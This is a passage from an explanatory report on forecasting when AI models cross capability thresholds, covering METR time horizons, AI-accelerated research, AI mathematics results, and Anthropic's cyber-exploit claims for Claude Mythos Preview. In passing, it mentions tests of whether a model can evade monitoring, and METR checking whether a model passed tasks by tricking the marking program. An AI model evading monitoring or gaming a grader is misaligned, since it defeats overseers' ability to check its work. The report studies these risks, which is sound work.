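Because of the first objection, loss can't be the only limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider scheme, because it would slow progress somewhat. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open-weight models apply to closed ones. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the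 limit held, so capability could leap when someone lifted or broke it.

Pachocki wrote of "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less about whether to use loss than about what to use with it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index can also miss risks, because a specialised biology model could have a low average score and still be dangerous.

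### Thresholds set on dangerous abilities

Company safety frameworks define capability thresholds by potential harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, describes the broader approach as "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to taking a certain precaution if a model can do a certain thing. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon a model will have that ability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments on frontier AI safety.

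An ability threshold captures progress from any source. If reinforcement learning or a better scaffold lets novices complete more steps of a simulated attack, the test score rises even if compute and loss haven't changed. But a commitment tied to the threshold is only as reliable as the test, and it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

Developers have often relied on easy tests to rule out danger. A model that fails a basic quiz on laboratory methods probably can't guide a novice through a biological attack. Once every model passes, the quiz no longer rules anything out, and the developer needs a slower, more expensive test with human participants. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is becoming a general problem, because companies justify releases partly by citing an upper limit on the risk.

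A low score can also mean that the tester didn't bring out the model's full ability. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved some tasks only with very large token budgets, so a tester who stopped early would have underestimated the models. A threshold for a dangerous ability therefore has to specify the scaffold, the tools and the inference budget. Otherwise two testers can disagree about whether the same model has crossed it.

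Ability tests also come late. A developer knows the compute budget before training and the loss at the end of pretraining, but it can test the finished model only after post-training, when its researchers may already want to use it. Kaplan supports two measures to deal with this, 机器之心 reports. The first is to have independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of staff, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. The second, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for a company to wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that it can be tested first.

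## Why the date of a threshold is hard to forecast

Even when people agree on where a threshold lies, predicting when a model will cross it takes three steps. The forecaster first predicts how fast a general measure of capability, such as the ECI, will rise as developers spend more on chips and research, then converts that measure into success at a kind of task, such as writing software that would take an engineer a week. Finally, the forecaster judges when success at the task will change something in practice. An error at any step moves the date, and errors in the same direction add up.

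### From money and research to an index

The ECI is fairly predictable over a few months. Epoch AI's trend line came within a point of the best score in September 2026. Forecasts go wrong mostly when the pace changes. A METR study of Anthropic, discussed in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), found that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

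Anthropic's models gained about 13 ECI points a year before the speed-up. A forecaster who kept using that pace would expect the company to reach a threshold 20 points above its best model in about 18 months. Anthropic would reach it in 14 months at 1.3 times the old pace, 9 months at twice the pace and 6 months at three times.

The new pace may not last either. Cotra estimates how much more Anthropic's researchers must be getting done to explain the doubling. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two count equally and only the work has increased, it must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's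 rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times.

On this account, help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. If it grows faster, progress speeds up again, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows. Outsiders can't easily tell which is more likely, because the published study leaves out most of the evidence METR found informative and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up.

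### METR's time horizon

People can't tell from an ECI score of 160 what a model can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put capability in units that people understand. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

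METR starts by timing people on its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's suite had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

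METR then runs each model six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. From these results METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person takes to complete the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 0.5 and 0.8, respectively.

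Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.5. Its curve gives these probabilities:

| Time a person takes | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 99% |
| 35 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% |
| 84 hours | 10% |

The 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. The figure in the 99% row comes only from the formula. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

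The date of a threshold therefore depends heavily on the reliability it requires. If horizons double every 3.6 months and β stays at 0.5, models will complete a task of a given length 80 per cent of the time about 10 months after they first complete it half the time, and 99 per cent of the time 33 months after that same point. A safeguard threshold may come earlier, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. Models would reach 10 per cent on the same task 16 months before they reach 50 per cent.

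A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would probably need less time.

A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may always succeed on some and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than one would expect from the average success rate.

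### The November 2026 update

In the first half of 2026, the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The longest task took a person 30 hours and very few took more than 16, so METR warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

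In METR's update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Under the old doubling time of seven months, they grew 3.3-fold a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

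Longer tasks leave room for the best models' scores to rise again, but they are hard to calibrate. Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is expensive, and some of them will give up or fail. METR had already relied more often on estimates of how long people take for its longer tasks, so the human data are weakest for the tasks that matter most for forecasts.

In an earlier revision in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. This suggests horizons don't depend heavily on exactly which software tasks METR includes, but it doesn't show what they would be on a very different kind of work.

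### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

METR calculates time horizons as if the time a person takes on each task were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

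The doubling time is so stable because it depends on ratios. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, so is every model's horizon. A measured rise from two hours to four is then a true rise from one hour to two, which is still one doubling.

One source of error in the level of METR's time horizons is that METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. A task that defeats most people can therefore look short if one fast expert completes it. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

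One possible bias could also change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. That would understate the newest models' horizons most, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Another problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although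 both are tenfold increases.

Outside that range the line fits quite well, so the flat stretch mainly affects older models, such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same line. Horizons could stall while models keep improving if difficulty rises steeply between a week and a month of human work, or rise quickly without much change in the models if difficulty flattens.

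Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a more reliable measure of how fast software ability is growing than of how many hours of work a model can do.

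### From the index to the task, and from the task to practice

Forecasters can also estimate a model's horizon from its index score before METR has tested it. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a straight line between Anthropic's index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and the line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. The line predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

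The close fit to past models is a poor guide to the error in these predictions, because both lie beyond the range that METR could measure reliably. A 40-hour horizon was longer than any task in the suite. The predicted 80% horizons, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were within range, so they could be checked.

The step from benchmark tasks to ordinary work may be the most uncertain. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to mark the result, while much real work involves other people and vague goals. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than marking it automatically. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

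METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons there also grew exponentially but started from different levels. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 was concentrated in programming and maths, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal research work. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must have been about 12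 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of the gap may come from the comparison, because the longer horizons are extrapolated from an index rather than measured on such tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower even a perfect model's success rate. Still, the 2.3-fold uncertainty in human times is far too small to explain a ratio of 33. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend, so the gap was widening.

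### Working out a date

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours, and a threshold lies at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to double five times. If the true starting level is 2.3 times higher or lower than measured, the wait changes as follows:

| True starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 hours | 14 months | 27 months |
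| 5 hours | 18 months | 35 months |
| 2.2 hours | 22 months | 43 months |

At the faster pace, a 2.3-fold error in the level moves the forecast date by 4.3 months. Choosing the wrong pace moves it by 17 months, while a 10 per cent error in the doubling time moves it by only 1.8 months. The hard part is knowing whether the recent pace will last, and we can't find that out by timing human experts more carefully.

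An error in the pace also matters more the further away the threshold is. If the threshold is one doubling away, the two paces give dates 3.4 months apart, which is a smaller difference than the error in the level causes. If it is ten doublings away, the dates are almost three years apart.

Now suppose the threshold is that a model can do a month of a company's real work, and that models manage tasks only one thirty-third as long in practice as on the benchmark. The horizon then has to double five more times, and the wait becomes about 36 months at the faster pace and 70 at the slower. These figures assume that the gap stays constant. The wait is longer if the gap widens, as Naam reports, and shorter if companies learn to divide their work into pieces that suit the models.

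### Tests at release and what comes later

METR usually measures a model's horizon around the time of the model's release. It tries to get the best performance it can, using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before making about a thousand runs on the main tasks. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether the model passed any task by tricking the marking program. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

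Even careful testers can use only the scaffolds and budgets available at the time. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to fourteen. That is 2.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the current pace. A tester with the smaller budget could have concluded that a ten-hour threshold was still more than eight months away, when the same models had already crossed it with the larger budget.

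If every release test understates capability by the same factor, the trend has the right slope, but every threshold arrives earlier than forecast. A factor of two would bring the date forward by 3.6 months. But the factor may change over time. Stronger models seem to depend less on their scaffolds, which would reduce it, while newer models make better use of very large budgets, which would increase it.

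A model can therefore cross a threshold without any new training. Suppose a safeguard threshold is set at 16 hours and a developer releases a model that scores 10 hours. Three months later, a new scaffold that lets the model complete tasks 1.6 times as long would bring it to the threshold. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a partial answer. They estimate the score that a model with a given amount of pretraining could reach after good post-training, which may be well above its score at release. They collected results for thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks and fitted a curve that 98 per cent of the models should fall on or below at each level of compute:

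attainable score = minimum + range / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(compute)))

With 10^24 operations of pretraining, the attainable score is about 54 per cent on the hardest level of MATH and 42 per cent on the science questions in GPQA. Suppose a developer's new model used that much compute and scores 40 per cent on the same MATH problems. The developer should expect that someone could raise the score to about 54 per cent with existing methods, and should plan its safeguards for the higher figure.

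Zhang and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to the models of one period and checking it against those of the next. If the curve still holds, about 2 per cent of the newer models should beat it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. On maths, a larger share beat the curve, and the attainable score kept rising. For a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the attainable score for a model of that size ended at only 52 per cent.

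The method works best where post-training has changed least, and reasoning training has made the biggest difference in subjects like maths. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the limit, which would become visible only when later models exceeded the curve. The six benchmarks also consist of questions that models answer in a standard set-up. The curve therefore gives a useful margin for known kinds of post-training, but not for an agent with better tools or twenty times as many tokens.

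### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who follow AI closely have been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 at arguments for very fast progress that year. Greenblatt had thought that developers' large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling faster, every 135 days in 2025 compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, but there had been no large jump.

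METR's central estimate of the horizon passed eight hours in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, about half a year later than those arguments had suggested. Greenblatt was right about the direction but predicted a horizon 3.5 times too high, which is only about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace.

Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Allowing for a possible speed-up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

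The 12-hour figure was weak evidence by itself, since the low end of its interval was close to the previous record holder's horizon. Later evidence supported Cotra's change of mind. In May, METR added to its chart an index-based prediction of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, which was already at the 80th percentile of the January forecast for December. But that figure was an extrapolation too, so the size of the January forecast's error depends partly on a conversion that METR could not check with its tasks at the time.

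Larger groups have also underestimated AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants gave probabilities for AI results that were known by mid-2025. AI specialists gave an average probability of 8.6 per cent to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and generalists with excellent forecasting records gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Across that result and three benchmarks, the specialists gave an average probability of about 25 per cent to what happened, and the generalists about 10 per cent. Four related outcomes are too few to rank the groups, but both expected slower progress than occurred, and the generalists' forecasting skill did not prevent the underestimate.

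These forecasts concerned test results, which have definite answers. Forecasts of wider effects are harder to score, and well-informed people still disagree about them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in maths.

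Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2040 exists because the dates are for different events, and AI could match the best experts years before companies have automated every job. But Patel and Erdil also seem to disagree about the nearer future. METR's chart can't settle that disagreement, because it is based mostly on tasks that a program can mark, and Patel's forecast requires the rapid progress in maths to carry over to work that no program can mark, such as choosing research directions.

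## Tests that separate a real threshold from hype

When a company announces that its new model can do something no earlier model could, other people have to judge the claim long before a trend line can confirm it. A claim is hype if it is stronger than the evidence offered for it, even if it later turns out to be true. Seven tests help to judge the evidence.

1. The tasks were new to the model. If the answer was in its training data, or a search could find it, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers or searches well.
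2. Someone can check the result. A proof is right or wrong no matter who produced it, whereas a business plan can impress its readers and still be bad.
3. Outsiders have reproduced the result. A company chooses its own tasks and set-up, and it gains from a good score.
4. The developer reports failures and human help. Ten solved problems mean a success rate of 100 per cent if the model tried ten, and 1 per cent if it tried a thousand.
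5. The developer states the cost and the budget. A better result may come from spending a hundred times as much on each task, and an answer that costs $1 million will change less in practice than the same answer for $100.
6. Older or weaker systems fail under the same conditions. If a new model finds nine flaws in a program and nobody tried the old model, the old one might have found eight.
7. The ability persists. It should work on other tasks, for other people and in later models, because a single demonstration may depend on luck.

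Failing the first test can refute a claim outright, but failure on the third on the day of an announcement usually means only that nobody has had time to try. None of the tests depends on whether the ability appeared suddenly, because all-or-nothing marking can make gradual progress look like a jump.

### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hard problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how a modest claim about these problems became a larger one in October 2025. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

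Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing published solutions that Bloom had not known about. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom personally knows of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

The claim was hype because it described a literature search as a series of mathematical discoveries. It failed the novelty test, and people could see this on the first day, because GPT-5 had found references to existing work. Most of the other tests would not have revealed the problem, since outsiders could check the solutions and an older model might well have failed to find them. GPT-5 had still shown a useful skill by finding solutions that the keeper of the list had overlooked.

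### The proofs of 2026

A year later, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The conjecture is roughly that the most extreme focusing is brief, so waves at a typical moment focus far less than in the worst case. According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean followed the next day.

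Lean is a programming language for proofs. A program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Anyone with the files can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument.

Lean alone could not have distinguished the two cases. It checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new, so it would also have accepted formal versions of the old Erdős solutions. The evidence that the local smoothing proof was new is that specialists are very unlikely to have overlooked an earlier published proof. The conjecture implies two other famous ones in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

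As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. Suppose someone wants to prove a property of all whole numbers greater than 5 but accidentally writes "greater than 5 and less than 5". No number fits that description, so Lean would accept a proof that all such numbers have the property, whatever it is. Short statements leave less room for such mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points to OpenAI's theorem on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

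Without a formal proof, a developer has to rely on expert readers. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had already solved them. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI could say only that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct, based on expert feedback.

Expert readers can still settle a case, as they did in May with another of Erdős's problems. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

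Mathematicians had expected the opposite result for decades, so the model could hardly have copied a known solution. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Bloom, who had exposed the false claim seven months earlier, contributed to the paper and gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught people something new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the proof as the first by AI that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if humans had done it alone.

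### Failure rates, budgets and older models in mathematics

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems at once in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried. It had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent.

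A tool that solves 6 per cent of major open problems is extraordinary, but it is different from one that solves nearly every problem a mathematician gives it. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the released proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

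Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, counting failures, was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

Other results took far more compute. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a century. A reader who saw only "AI solves famous problem" in both months could not have known that one result took a few hours of ordinary computing and the other took thousands of coordinated agents.

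The Navier–Stokes announcement also shows how a true claim can fail a test when it is first announced. OpenAI told reporters about the result on a press call before publishing the proof, so nobody outside the company could check it. Other mathematicians had meanwhile published proofs of related results that anyone could verify by machine. Quanta Magazine later reported that OpenAI's proof had passed a check in Lean, but people were still right to withhold judgement on the day of the call.

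There is some evidence on how older models would have done on problems that a newer model solved. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, with Lean certificates. It put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000 and stated that humans had used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. One of the ten extends a theorem that Yuen proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen reports that GPT-5.5 made little progress on the problem when he tried it a month before the announcement. One informal attempt is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have used a better prompt or a bigger budget. A fair comparison would give both models the same instructions and number of tokens.

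A company can treat other researchers badly and still have a valid proof. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports complaints about how OpenAI released the August results, but these complaints don't bear on whether the proofs are right. An expert's involvement doesn't show that a result is correct either. On the day OpenAI announced its local smoothing result, it also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. 张 reports that three researchers, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, agreed to lead a review of the disproof but warned people not to treat their participation as certification.

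By late October, the ability had lasted five months and appeared across many areas of mathematics. It went beyond finding counterexamples, which made up only 21 per cent of the 372 results. But this doesn't show that the ability extends outside mathematics. Marcus suggests that OpenAI may have exploited a field in which computers can check the answers, with no wider generality. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. The evidence therefore supports a threshold in research mathematics, but its effects elsewhere remain uncertain.

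### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It claimed a jump in the model's general capability and a leap in its ability to find software flaws and build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The claimed leap in finding and exploiting flaws was Anthropic's main reason for not releasing the model to everyone.

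For general capability, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted two straight lines to its models' scores over time and compared the slopes before and after a chosen model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, gives the results for three choices:

| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
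| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview, which appeared two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced a model with the same score two months later than it did, the last slope would have been about half as steep. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, and that it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI.

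Later models suggest it didn't continue at the highest rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. On the public index, Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, released in June, 7.5 points above Opus 4.6. At 67 points a year, the gain over the four months between those two models would have been 23 points, and the differences between Anthropic's index and the public one are too small to explain the gap.

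Mythos Preview therefore looks more like a single jump of about eight points than the start of a fourfold speedup. The lower ratios held up better, since METR's later study also found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled from October 2025. Nobody could have known this in April, because it took several more models to show whether the jump would repeat.

### What outsiders measured in cybersecurity

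Outsiders could check very little of the second claim on the first day. Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would be irresponsible. It argued that the small share it could discuss already clearly showed "a substantial leap".

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two independent tests. On expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulation, and did so in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16 with the same budget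 of 100 million tokens.

These results meet several of the tests because an outside body used its own tasks, stated the budget, reported the failed attempts and tested older models the same way. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

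Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal, partly because evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Scores on several benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a difference. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that on a harder benchmark, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of success on 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on only one or two. But GPT-5.5 cost much less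 to run, so it may have been the better choice for most work.

### Smaller models and the same flaws

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which became the best-known objection. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. One of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

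The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented such results as evidence that small open models could reproduce most of what Anthropic had shown. But Anthropic had told Mythos Preview to look for flaws in a whole program, while Fort gave the models the relevant code and explained its context. The question about OpenBSD also included a hint about where the mistake was. Fort says the experiment does not show that these models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

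The eight-out-of-eight result is also weak evidence without a test on sound code, because a program that always answered "flawed" would get the same score. When a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. They reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. In a large program with thousands of sound functions, most of these models would raise so many false alarms that the real flaws would be hard to find.

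The security company Semgrep came closer to equal conditions. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Semgrep gave tools and the files containing the two flaws to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked them to find vulnerabilities without further hints. None found either flaw in any trial. Even when Semgrep pointed out the right function, the models mostly failed.

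That supports Anthropic, but a good scaffold can change the result. AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again using cheap models in its own system, though it did not report the same success with OpenBSD. AISLE sells a product that competes with Mythos Preview in this field, so it has an interest in showing that the system around the model matters more than the model. It also has evidence for this view. After Mythos Preview found one minor security flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily tested program for transferring data, AISLE's system found six more.

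Results from Firefox gave the opposite impression. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models with the same budget might have found many of these flaws too. If a new model finds 300 flaws with $10 million of computing and an old one finds 30 with $1 million, the counts alone give no reason to think the new model is better.

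The comparison with weaker systems confirmed only half of Anthropic's claim about cybersecurity. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a real leap in building exploits, but that it was unclear how much better, if at all, it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It did raise fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save people a lot of work.

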